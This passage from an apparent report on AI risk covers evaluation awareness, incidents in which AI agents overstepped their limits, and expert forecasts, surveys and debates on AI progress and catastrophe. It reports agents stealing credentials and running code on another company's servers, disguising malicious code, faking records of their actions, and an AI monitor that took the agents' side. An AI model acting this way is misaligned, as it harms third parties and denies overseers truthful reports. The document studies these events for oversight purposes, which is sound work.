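All of this evidence comes from tests or training, and a model that suspects it is being tested may behave differently than it would in real use. The results could therefore overstate or understate how well today's systems can be controlled.

Suppose a model recognises nine out of ten tests and behaves perfectly in those, but misbehaves in 10% of the tests it mistakes for real work. Testers would see misbehaviour in 1% of runs, and users would see it in 10%. If a model instead misbehaves only when it takes a situation to be simulated, tests exaggerate the danger. AISI acknowledges that this may have affected Astra's results, because the model may have recognised the simulation. AISI's analysis of the July runs gives mixed evidence about when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

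Anthropic's incidents show that the second kind of error can cause harm. Mythos 5 did real damage because it wrongly believed it was in a test. As testers make simulations more realistic, a model will have more reason to suspect that a real target is simulated. A model that won't deceive or attack people even in a simulation would avoid this problem. Anthropic seems to agree. It says the lengths Mythos 5 went to were less than ideal whatever the model believed, and that it will train for this.

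### Who checks the companies' accounts?

Hugging Face reported the intrusion to the police before it knew that OpenAI was responsible, and AISI has no model to sell. That makes it hard to believe the suspicion of some commentators, reported by Pinsent Masons, that the incidents were a publicity stunt to show off powerful products. A better objection is that the companies supplied most of the evidence about themselves.

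METR's investigation was the most independent of these accounts, but OpenAI still set its limits. Three investigators spent six days at the company. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits for their analysis. OpenAI chose the dates they could examine and could remove confidential details from the report. METR says that, except where it states otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions. The agreement excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The Decoder reports that, shortly before the investigation began, METR called for outside investigations that trace such behaviour to its causes and acknowledged that a full one could take weeks or months.

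The investigators also had far too much material to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to search the transcripts. It made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case it failed to make clear that an agent had disguised malicious code as a routine change. METR saw no sign that the model lied, but isn't confident that its investigators would have noticed. This is an example of the problem with using one AI system to judge another when both may share the same fault.

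It is also hard to predict from these cases how later models will behave. Anthropic's newest model was the only one of its three to stop, while OpenAI's newer models did worse than older ones at staying within scope. It helped investigators that the agents wrote down openly what they were trying to do, even when they were planning to falsify the record of their actions. About 7% of the transcripts contained faked entries, and the ones METR found were small, obvious experiments. If later models falsify records more skilfully, or stop explaining their aims in their notes, an attack like the one in July would be much harder to reconstruct.

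## What do experts forecast, and how accurate have they been?

Most experts who answer surveys expect AI to improve a great deal by 2030, but they disagree about when it will match people at everything and how likely it is to end in disaster. Economists expect the economy to stay fairly close to its present course. Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI's progress on tests of ability. That is a reason to take shorter timelines seriously, but it is much weaker evidence about whether their forecasts of jobs, growth or extinction are wrong.

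### Three scenarios for 2030

The most detailed economic forecasts come from *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, by Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026). Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI specialists from companies and policy institutes, 38 superforecasters (people with a record of accurately forecasting world events) and 401 members of the public. The questionnaire took about eight hours. Respondents gave the probability that each of three scenarios would best describe AI at the end of 2030.

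| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Good literature reviews | Laboratory systems that quickly improve solar cells | Years of research in months or days |
| Freelance software jobs | Half of those that take a person a day | Nearly all of those that take five days | Better than every freelancer |
| Robots | Unload dishwashers in some homes | Do the dishes as fast as people | Help in any home or factory |
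| Economists | 39% | 47% | 14% |
| Superforecasters | 45% | 42% | 13% |
| Public | 41% | 41% | 18% |

The scenarios describe what AI can do as cheaply and reliably as people, whether or not anyone uses it.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which helped run the study, had already used similar scenarios in its regular survey of experts, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. Critics objected that even the slow scenario assumes a lot of progress, and that respondents couldn't choose "almost no progress". One of the panel's researchers replied that respondents only pick the best match, so "slow" includes anything slower, and that some respondents thought the slow scenario had already happened. That is now plausible for software, where METR measured a time horizon of at least 16 hours in March 2026, although its tasks aren't freelance jobs.

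Critics also found a mistake in how the institute reported the panel's answers. It had asked what share of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030, then presented the average answer as a probability. A panelist who was certain of slow progress, but expected 30% of the panel to choose another scenario, would have answered 70% for slow progress. The institute corrected its report. Karger and colleagues describe their figures as each respondent's probability, so this objection seems to affect them less.

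### What economists expect for growth, work and wealth

The median economist forecasts growth of 2.5% a year, both up to 2029 and in the late 2040s. That is barely above the recent average, though higher than most official forecasts. To explain their forecasts, economists most often pointed to how slowly earlier technologies, such as electricity and computers, had spread. They also mentioned ageing populations, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips.

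The next table compares forecasts for 2050. The growth figures are yearly averages for 2045 to 2049.

| | Recent figure | Economists, overall | Economists, if progress is rapid | AI specialists, if rapid | Superforecasters, if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic growth | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 5.3% | 4.0% |
| Adults working or seeking work | 62.6% | 58.3% | 55.0% | 54.0% | 54.6% |
| Wealth held by the richest tenth | 71.2% | 75.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% | 75.0% |

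On these figures, rapid progress would make the American economy 25% larger in 2050 than economists otherwise expect. It would also eliminate about ten million jobs. That is roughly half of the fall in labour-force participation, and ageing explains most of the rest. The changes would be large, but all have precedents. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the study, notes that the richest tenth last held 80% of American wealth in 1939.

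Economists expect neither utopia nor collapse even if machines surpass people at most mental and physical tasks. In this rapid scenario, they forecast 6% unemployment in 2050, well below Amodei's 10–20%. They expect the median household's real income to rise from about $81,000 to $100,000, but average life satisfaction to fall slightly, from 6.7 to 6.5 on a ten-point scale.

Growth of 3.5% is hard to reconcile with machines that can do most work as cheaply as people. In some of the economic models Karger and colleagues review, such machines make growth many times faster. The economists may account for how slowly firms change better than the models do. Karger and colleagues also raise the possibility that the forecasts stayed too close to the past because the survey displayed historical data prominently beside the questions. The economists were also much less certain than the medians alone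 suggest. For rapid progress, their typical 80% range runs from 1% to 7% for growth and from 45.5% to 61% for workforce participation. At 45.5% participation, tens of millions of people would have left the workforce.

Economists and the public disagree more about policy than about the forecasts. Among the public, 57% support a job guarantee and 48% support a universal basic income, compared with 14% and 37% of economists. Economists prefer retraining, which 72% support.

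### Do they disagree about AI or about its effects?

Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that people expect different economic futures mainly because they expect different AI. Karger and colleagues tested this by combining each economist's scenario probabilities and economic forecasts, then measuring how much of the total variation in possible outcomes came from the probabilities and how much from the forecasts.

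| Source of variation | Growth, late 2040s | Participation, 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty | 80% | 60% |
| Disagreement about outcomes within a scenario | 19% | 40% |
| Disagreement about how likely rapid progress is | 0.3% | 0.2% |

So in this calculation, economists' disagreement comes almost entirely from different views on what capable AI would do to the economy, rather than on how capable it will be. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that two people may have imagined different AI under the same label, which would inflate the figure in the second row.

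The last row is also small because these economists think rapid progress would change so little. A quarter of them put the probability of rapid progress at 7% or less, and a quarter put it at 20% or more. If rapid progress adds one percentage point to growth, raising its probability from 7% to 20% raises a person's overall growth forecast by only 0.13 points. If it led to growth of 30% a year, as some of the literature discusses, the same change in probability would raise the forecast by about 3.6 points. The result therefore applies to disagreement among economists who mostly expect modest effects. Cunningham could still be right about why they disagree with people who expect explosive growth.

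### When do researchers expect human-level AI?

Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences and journals. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the answers of 2,778 researchers in 2023. AI Impacts conducted the newest round in December 2024 but published it only in September 2026, announcing it in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on that round, gives the dates by which researchers saw a 50% chance of two events.

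| Survey | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | Machines could fully automate every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | – |
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

Researchers surveyed in 2024 expected machines to do every task better than humans by 2042, but didn't expect them to be able to do every occupation until 56 years later. The gap is puzzling because occupations consist of tasks, so a machine that did every task better could presumably do every occupation. The survey's organisers can't fully explain it. Perhaps people who read "occupation" think of everything a radiologist or judge does, including tasks that nobody lists. A summary that says only that researchers expect human-level AI by 2042 leaves out their much later forecast for occupations.

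The first date moved 17 years earlier between the 2022 and 2024 surveys. Good forecasters should be about as likely to revise a date later as earlier, so repeated revisions to earlier dates suggest that respondents had underestimated the pace of progress. Three revisions are too few to prove this. The newest answers predate the 2026 systems, so they may already be out of date.

Over a longer period, the date has moved less. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) surveyed 170 people in 2012 and 2013, and their median date for a machine that could do most professions as well as a typical person was 2040. That is a much lower standard than doing every task better. Earlier opinion was more sceptical. At a 2006 conference, 41% of those who answered said machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% said it would take over 50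 years.

The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies do, according to Portfolio. Members of the public expected less progress than the experts did in 71% of the forecasts.

The AI Futures Project, whose researchers wrote *AI 2027*, expects much faster change. Its November 2026 update, cited in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), is titled *Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All*.

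### How likely do researchers think disaster is?

Many researchers think both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes are possible. In 2023, Grace and colleagues found that 68% of researchers thought good outcomes from human-level AI were more likely than bad ones. But 48% of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, and 59% of the pessimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one.

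Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave an average probability of 24% to an "extremely good" outcome and 18% to an "extremely bad" one. Attendees of conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI) gave 28% and 24%, while the most cited AI researchers gave 20% and 8%. Because the people most interested in AGI gave higher probabilities to both extremes, a survey that attracts them will overstate both the hope and the fear in the wider field.

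AI Impacts also asks researchers for the chance that AI causes "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024, but the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when fairly few of them change their minds. The answers also vary widely. Hanania points out in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of the researchers in 2024 said 1% or less and another quarter said 25% or more.

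AI Impacts' surveys had low response rates, 15% in 2023 and about 10% in 2024, when it sent the survey to 19,874 addresses. A reader commenting on the 2023 results, presented in *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024), objected that researchers who don't worry about AI may not have opened the survey. Grace, who leads the surveys, responds to such doubts in AI Impacts' *FAQ* and thinks misunderstandings have led people to underestimate how robust the method is.

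When AI Impacts combined three versions of the question in 2024, 51% of 1,489 researchers, or about 760 people, put the risk at 10% or more. Even if nobody else on the mailing list agreed with them, that many published researchers are hardly a fringe. But we can't conclude from the survey that half the field agrees. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies publish less than they used to.

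People who choose to attend an event on AI risk are a much worse sample. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that attendees at one such event at Harvard gave a mean answer of 50.5% before it began, on a slightly different version of the same question.

Survey answers also depend on whether researchers have to think of the risk themselves. Portfolio mentions a survey of over 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in answer to an open-ended question. Someone can believe in a 10% chance of catastrophe and still worry more about disinformation, which 83% of the AI Impacts respondents thought deserved substantial or extreme concern.

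Survey results on slowing AI development also need careful interpretation. In the 2024 survey, 34% of researchers said faster progress would make them most optimistic, and 34% said slower progress would. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a new survey in which more than half favour slowing or stopping the most advanced development. The summer's break-ins may have changed minds, but the results could also differ because the two surveys asked different people different questions.

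The largest wording effect comes from a 2023 study by the Forecasting Research Institute. People who gave the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage had a median answer of 5%. When the institute asked for odds in the form "one in X" and gave examples such as the odds of being struck by lightning, the median was one in 15 million. The first figure is 750,000 times the second. Very small chances are awkward to express as percentages, and the lightning example may push people towards tiny ones. The size of the gap shows that people don't have a precise number in mind when they answer.

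### What does "p(doom)" measure?

"P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the probability that AI leads to disaster. These figures spread quickly because they are short, but people use them for different events and time periods. The table includes recent examples and two from earlier in the report. A dash means the reported statement included no time period.

| Person | Estimate | Event | Period |
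|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Over 10% | Extinction | Ten years |
| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | At least 10% | Extinction | – |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly OpenAI and Google DeepMind | About 50% | Extinction | – |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | 70% | Extinction | Three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 10–25% | Catastrophe, including from misuse | – |
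| Joe Carlsmith | Over 10% | Existential catastrophe from AI that seeks power | By 2070 |

*Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) quotes Williams's estimate of 70% over three years alongside Irving's. Williams's estimate is seven times Hubinger's 10% over ten years, and the gap in annual risk is even larger. If the risk were the same every year, Williams's figure would be about 33% a year and Hubinger's about 1%. Williams's estimate also applies only if nobody slows AI down. To use invented numbers, if he thought there was a 50% chance of an effective slowdown that would cut the risk to 10%, his overall estimate would be 40%.

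Journalists can easily get such details wrong. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) correctly reports that Hubinger's estimate covers the next decade, but the summary at the top refers to "this decade", which ends years earlier.

The surveys also ask about different outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute asks about a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity, according to Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article. That would include an engineered virus that killed a billion people, which AI Impacts' question would probably exclude if humanity later recovered. AI Impacts' question would cover a permanent loss of human power in which nobody died, which the institute's would not.

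People who publicly give high figures are also not a random sample of AI researchers. Irving and Nanda gave theirs in interviews for Palisade Research, a non-profit. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Palisade found interviewees through its own contacts and admits that safety team members are over-represented. Nanda called his own figure "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

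### How accurate have the forecasters been?

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which superforecasters and subject experts made forecasts and tried to change each other's minds. The two groups still disagreed about AI afterward. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), the tournament's report, gives the median forecast for the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 as 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts.

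Nobody can score those forecasts yet, but some of the short-term questions now have answers. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

| Result by mid-2025 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25.0% |
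| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters more so. Four results are a small sample, and three involve mathematics or exam questions, so one mistake could explain most of the table. Superforecasters often start from how frequently similar things have happened, which works well for elections and wars but badly for a technology without close precedents.

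Later forecasts have the same bias. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that in a 2025 survey of the institute's panel, a quarter of the experts gave an 81% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems by 2040, and another quarter gave only 30%. If OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof stands, AI solved one 14 years before that date. A common way to score a forecast is to square the gap between the probability and the outcome, with 0 as a perfect score. The 81% forecast would then score 0.04 and the 30% forecast 0.49, about twice as bad as the 0.25 for a forecast of 50%. In a 2026 report, *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the institute says recent benchmark results suggest that its median expert substantially underestimates progress.

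People who expect fast change have overestimated it. Measured progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as *AI 2027* predicted, and the earliest version of Amodei's unemployment forecast did not come true. AI's abilities have so far improved faster than the typical expert predicted, but more slowly than the boldest forecasters did.

### From benchmarks to society

The experts in the 2022 tournament were less wrong about benchmarks, which is some evidence in favour of their forecasts about extinction, because very capable AI is one premise of the argument that AI could cause extinction. But the argument also needs AI to have harmful goals and people to fail to stop it, and a score on a mathematics test is little evidence of either.

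AI's economic effects depend on how people use it as well as on what it can do. A laboratory can raise a benchmark score within months by working on it directly, but the labor force participation rate depends on decisions by millions of managers, customers and officials. Kokotajlo's 2021 essay was very accurate about the technology but mostly wrong about its effects on society. An economist could do the reverse, underestimating AI's capabilities but still forecasting growth correctly because firms adopt it slowly.

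Karger and colleagues have some direct evidence that forecasts of AI progress and forecasts of the economy can move separately. When the institute's panel answered similar questions in February 2026, its members gave rapid progress a higher probability than the original respondents had, but their economic forecasts were hardly different. That is reasonable if adoption is the main obstacle. It could also mean the panel's members haven't yet thought through what faster progress would do.

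Some of these forecasts can be tested soon. The median economist expects 61% of adults to be working or looking for work in 2030 under the conditions they think likely, and about 59% if AI progress is rapid. Extinction forecasts are much harder to test. Another decade without a catastrophe would be strong evidence against Williams's 70%, provided nobody had slowed AI down. It would be much weaker evidence against a 10% forecast, because anyone who gave extinction a 10% chance already expected to survive the decade.

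## Why do informed people still disagree?

In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters and AI experts argued for months about extinction, but neither group persuaded the other much. Some readers suspected that the superforecasters hadn't absorbed the main arguments for AI risk, and others that the experts spent too much time with people who agreed with them. If either was right, a longer and better discussion should bring the two groups' views closer together, so the Forecasting Research Institute arranged one.

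### Eight weeks of argument

The project ran in April and May 2023 as an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find evidence that could change their minds. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published the full report as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* and later published *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025) in the journal Risk Analysis.

The organisers recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 below 1%. They also recruited 11 concerned participants, who were AI safety researchers and generalists expected to put the risk above 10%. For eight weeks, both groups read, made forecasts, and debated in an online forum and on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant spent 31.

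The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The researchers defined such a catastrophe as extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. A future in which AI ruled over billions of healthy people wouldn't count.

| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Median at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
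| Median at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Range at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |

Even this small change had little to do with the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them did so because politicians and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after GPT-4's release.

Both groups could summarise the other side's best arguments fairly well, so simple misunderstanding doesn't explain the disagreement. The concerned participants knew, for example, that the sceptics thought it would be very hard to kill everyone, and the sceptics knew why the concerned group expected companies to rush. Some people still felt misunderstood, so the groups may have misunderstood each other in deeper ways that a good summary can't reveal.

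Such stubbornness is common in science. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34% of scientists who had taken part in adversarial collaborations said their beliefs had changed, 24% said they had not and 41% said it was complicated. The organisers of the AI project also chose participants for their strong disagreement, so the gap between the medians does not measure how divided the wider field is.

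### How much could one answer change?

A crux is a question whose answer would change someone's view on a larger dispute. The participants and organisers suggested about 250 possible cruxes, then made forecasts on the most promising ones. Nearly all of those will have an answer by 2030.

Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate a good crux with a concerned participant who puts the risk at 25%. She sees a 20% chance that the answer will be yes, which would lower her estimate to 6.2%. If the answer is no, her estimate will rise to 29.7%. The average is what she believes now:

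0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%

A forecaster's current estimate should equal the average of the estimates she might hold after learning the answer to a question, weighted by how likely she thinks each answer is. If she expected the answer to lower her estimate on average, she should lower it already. By the researchers' measure, the median concerned participant's best crux, the question whose answer would most inform their forecast, was worth only about 5% as much as knowing for certain whether the catastrophe would happen.

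The same arithmetic explains why the sceptics could hardly expect to change their estimates much. Someone whose estimate is 0.1% can't also believe there is more than a 10% chance of learning something that will raise it to 1%, since 10% of 1% is already 0.1%.

The best shared crux was whether METR, or a similar group, would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can devise effective ways to replicate on their own, acquire resources and avoid being switched off "in the wild". The table shows how the answer would affect the views of a typical pair, whom the researchers called Blake and Yael.

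| | Blake, a sceptic | Yael, concerned | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk estimate in 2023 | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Chance that the answer is yes | 15% | 31.5% | – |
| Risk estimate if yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Risk estimate if no | 0.20% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Rosenberg and colleagues combine the pair's forecasts into a 22% chance of a yes. The expected gap is then 0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2, or about 21.7 points, only one point less than before. They report a reduction of 5.35%, slightly more than this subtraction gives, because they measure disagreement on a logarithmic scale.

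If the evaluators found nothing, Yael's estimate would fall slightly, bringing it closer to Blake's. A positive finding would widen the gap, although Blake would react less to one than most sceptics. The median sceptic would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1% after a positive finding, but gave such a finding only a 1% chance.

Other cruxes did worse, partly because the groups were uncertain about different things. The concerned participants wanted to know about progress in alignment, while the sceptics wanted to know about lethal technologies and AI that seeks power. For each group, the most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. If three of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates, the median concerned participant's estimate would fall to 6%, but seven of the nine sceptics who considered this question wouldn't change theirs at all.

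Some widely discussed developments would hardly affect either group's views. The typical member of each group would be no more or less worried if American economic growth averaged over 4% a year, or if a law required tests before companies deploy AI. Even if AI solved novel mathematical problems, the concerned participants would be only slightly less worried, and the sceptics' views would stay almost the same. This suggests that the proofs of 2026 changed fewer minds about extinction than about what AI can do.

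### Has the crux been met?

As of late 2026, AI agents don't appear able to copy themselves to outside servers and avoid being switched off, although some of the abilities they would need look closer. In July, OpenAI's agents took credentials and ran their code on Hugging Face's servers, which is a way of acquiring resources. But running some code on another company's server is much easier than copying an entire model there and keeping it going after people notice. Hugging Face shut the agents out and OpenAI ended the runs, so the agents didn't show that they could avoid being switched off.

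The condition about avoiding shutdown is also vague. An AI that rents servers from several cloud companies, so that one copy survives if another is deleted, could arguably meet it. Breaking into secured data centres that hold the specialised hardware the largest models need would be much harder. Evaluators could agree on what a model did and still disagree about whether that settled the question.

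The event in a related crux may already have happened. The participants forecast whether, by 2030, developers would disable or destroy one of their own AI systems, costing at least $10 million, after it displayed "power-seeking behavior". The median forecast was 5% among the sceptics and 30% among the concerned. OpenAI has ended all use of the experimental model behind most of the July attack, and many of its agents had looked for generally useful credentials. Whether that counts depends on what the model cost and on whether collecting passwords to pass a test is power-seeking. If it does count, the 2023 forecasts imply more worry in both groups and a wider gap between them. The median risk estimate would be 0.20% among the sceptics and 30% among the concerned, compared with 0.12% and about 18% if no such shutdown happened by 2030.

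### Why a thousand years brings them closer

The groups agreed much more when the researchers asked about a wider range of harms over a longer period. These harms included extinction, the loss of half the population, and a fall in average well-being below four on a ten-point scale.

| When AI first causes severe harm | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
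| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Not within the thousand years | 70% | 60% |

These are medians, so the columns don't add up to 100%. Over the whole period, the sceptics saw a 30% chance of severe harm and the concerned participants a 40% chance.

How much of the convergence comes from the longer period depends on whether one compares the forecasts by ratio or by percentage points. For existential catastrophe by 2100, the concerned group's final median was 167 times the sceptics'. For severe harm by the same date, it was less than five times as high, so widening the definition alone removes most of the difference in ratio. But the wider definition increases the gap in percentage points from about 20 to 27, and the gap shrinks to 10 only when the forecast period is extended to a thousand years.

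Both groups expected very capable AI. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that by 2100 it would surpass people's mental performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. The sceptics expected robots to lag behind and some important tasks to keep needing people, and they thought societies might choose not to use the technology widely.

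The agreement over a thousand years probably means less than it seems to. Nobody has a track record of forecasting events as far ahead as 2700, and an answer of 30% or 40% may just mean that the forecaster doesn't know. People who expect the danger in 2450 rather than 2045 can also leave much of the work to later generations.

### Where the arguments part

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) instead examines arguments that people have already made in public. It used language models to analyse interviews from episodes 1 to 493 of the Lex Fridman podcast, released between 2018 and March 2026. DeepSeek and Claude each broke the guests' arguments into premises, and GPT-4.1 compared the results and produced a final version. The models then paired optimistic and pessimistic arguments on the same topic and looked for claims that couldn't both be true.

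The researchers separate root disagreements from those that would disappear if the speakers settled a more basic disagreement. The table shows what kinds of claims the root disagreements were about. Most of the rest were about definitions.

| Kind of claim | Example | Existential risk | Jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Can good AI systems undo the damage a bad one does? | 40.1% | 37.8% |
| Forecast | Will AI improve gradually? | 25.7% | 47.8% |
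| Fact | Have countermeasures always followed new technologies? | 19.0% | 7.5% |
| Value | Is a gain for most people worth the harm to some? | 11.1% | 6.7% |

Facts made up over a third of the premises in both debates but caused a much smaller share of the disagreements. On jobs, the central dispute was whether AI will create new work as earlier technologies did. Values mattered more in a third debate, on AI companions, where people disagreed over whether a relationship with a machine is good.

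LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can control superintelligence indefinitely, both regard extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety work to keep up, and whether other AI systems could make a failure recoverable. Four of their other disagreements depend on whether progress will be gradual. LeCun also argues that countermeasures have always followed breakthroughs, while Yampolskiy says there is no second chance after extinction. The models labeled this source of disagreement factual, but Yampolskiy could accept everything LeCun says about the past and still doubt that it is a good guide to the future. The percentages therefore depend heavily on how the models label a claim.

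Altman and the investor Ray Dalio both expect AI to eliminate jobs. They disagree about whether the gains will spread widely and whether displaced workers will recover without government help. They also disagree about values, because Dalio thinks the harm to social stability calls for urgent action even if people benefit on average. Better evidence could narrow the first two disagreements, but it can't establish how much a society owes to those who lose. The comparison is a little unfair to both men, because Dalio spoke years before ChatGPT existed and Altman has written elsewhere that he worries about the balance between capital and labour.

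All this comes from one podcast, whose host chooses the guests and favours technical subjects. About three quarters of the conclusions rested on at least one premise that the speaker never stated and the models had to supply. Two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted arguments, accepted 196 without reservation and found nothing invented. But they checked only the extraction, not how the models classified the disagreements. They also used the same 30 summaries as an earlier check that had produced more complaints, so this wasn't a test on new material.

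Koçak and colleagues point out that the adversarial collaboration also found little moral conflict. This is weaker support than it seems, because the collaboration dealt mostly with probabilities. Two people who agree on a 5% risk of extinction could still disagree about whether faster cures for cancer would justify that risk, and a forecasting exercise would record them as agreeing.

### Different starting points

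Many of the sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, which makes human extinction within a century look very unlikely. The concerned group started from what happened to other species when a more intelligent one arrived. Many large mammals, for example, died out on most continents after humans reached them. Both observations are true, but neither group can show that its own is the right comparison for AI.

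A starting assumption can matter more than the evidence that follows. Suppose one person begins with a 10% estimate of catastrophe and another with 0.1%. They then see evidence that both consider five times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. The first person's odds rise from 1 in 9 to 5 in 9, a probability of about 36%. The second person's rise from 1 in 999 to 5 in 999, or about 0.5%. Both have reasoned correctly, and the gap between them has grown from 10 points to 35. (The numbers are invented.)

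*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* describes Robert Aumann's proof that perfectly rational people with the same starting probabilities can't keep disagreeing once each knows the other's conclusion and that the other is rational. The AI participants knew one another's forecasts and kept disagreeing, probably because they had different starting probabilities or didn't fully trust one another's reasoning.

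The concerned group gave more weight to arguments with several steps, while the sceptics wanted to see AI do something dangerous first. Experience may explain part of this difference. In a forecasting project that compared superforecasters with other participants, questions stayed open for an average of only 214 days, which rewards people who distrust dramatic stories. AI safety researchers spend their careers looking for failures that haven't happened yet. Neither habit has had a fair test on questions that take decades to resolve.

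People may also mean different things by a probability. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses the example of a six-sided die on which one side is known to have a star and three others might have one. The chance of rolling a star is between one in six and four in six. A sceptic who counts only the danger that has been demonstrated and an opponent who counts everything they can't rule out may give very different numbers, even if they know the same things. That can't account for the whole gap between 0.12% and 20%, but asking for a range as well as a single figure would show how much of the gap reflects real disagreement.

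### Who gains from being right?

Neither study measured what people stand to gain or lose from their views, though this could influence every side. A safety researcher whose fears are justified may be doing some of the most important work in history, and the field's funding depends on other people sharing those fears. A superforecaster gains less from either answer but has a reputation built on methods that favour predictions of modest change. LeCun is developing an alternative to language models, and that work would have less purpose if language models were enough. Narayanan and Kapoor are known for their scepticism about AI, so they would have something to lose by changing their minds. Open Philanthropy, which pays for much research on AI risk, funded the adversarial collaboration, and its staff recommended or approved the experts in the concerned group.

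It is hard to tell whether someone's job has distorted their judgement, because people also choose jobs that fit what they already believe. Someone who thinks AI could kill everyone has a good reason to go into AI safety, and someone who thinks the idea is silly will work on something else. The two groups would disagree even if nobody changed their opinion to suit an employer. Giving something up for a view, as Coxon did by resigning from Anthropic, is somewhat better evidence of sincerity, but sincere people can still be wrong.

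Loyalty to a group may contribute to disagreement as much as money does. Each group in the collaboration would have learned most if its own peers had changed their minds. That is partly reasonable, since people trust those whose reasoning they know, but it means good evidence may have little effect until someone on their own side repeats it.

### What two opposing teams agreed on

In November 2025, Kokotajlo and two of his co-authors on *AI 2027* published a joint statement with Narayanan and Kapoor in the magazine Asterisk, showing more agreement than their essays would suggest. All five agreed that AI will remain a normal technology until it reaches what they called strong AGI, and that strong AGI would not be normal if it arrived and came into use soon. Much of their dispute is therefore about forecasting whether and when that will happen, and they all accepted that it might not happen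 this decade.

They also expected AI to matter at least as much as the internet. They thought it would soon beat most existing benchmarks but might keep failing at mundane tasks. Results on FrontierMath have since supported the benchmark prediction. All five considered alignment unsolved and thought that, for now, AI should not make important decisions or control critical systems.

They supported transparency, audits and governments with the expertise to follow what AI companies are doing. They thought AI's spread through the economy was generally good, but that an intelligence explosion inside a secretive company would be bad and that governments should watch for one.

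The statement shows that people can support some of the same laws without agreeing on a date for AGI, though the five people who signed it can't speak for everyone who shares their expectations, and Yudkowsky or LeCun might have refused to sign. People who disagree about the date will find it harder to agree on policies with serious downsides if the danger is distant. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather build resilience than restrict which models companies may release, which makes sense if society has decades to adapt but much less sense if AI takes over AI research in a year or two.
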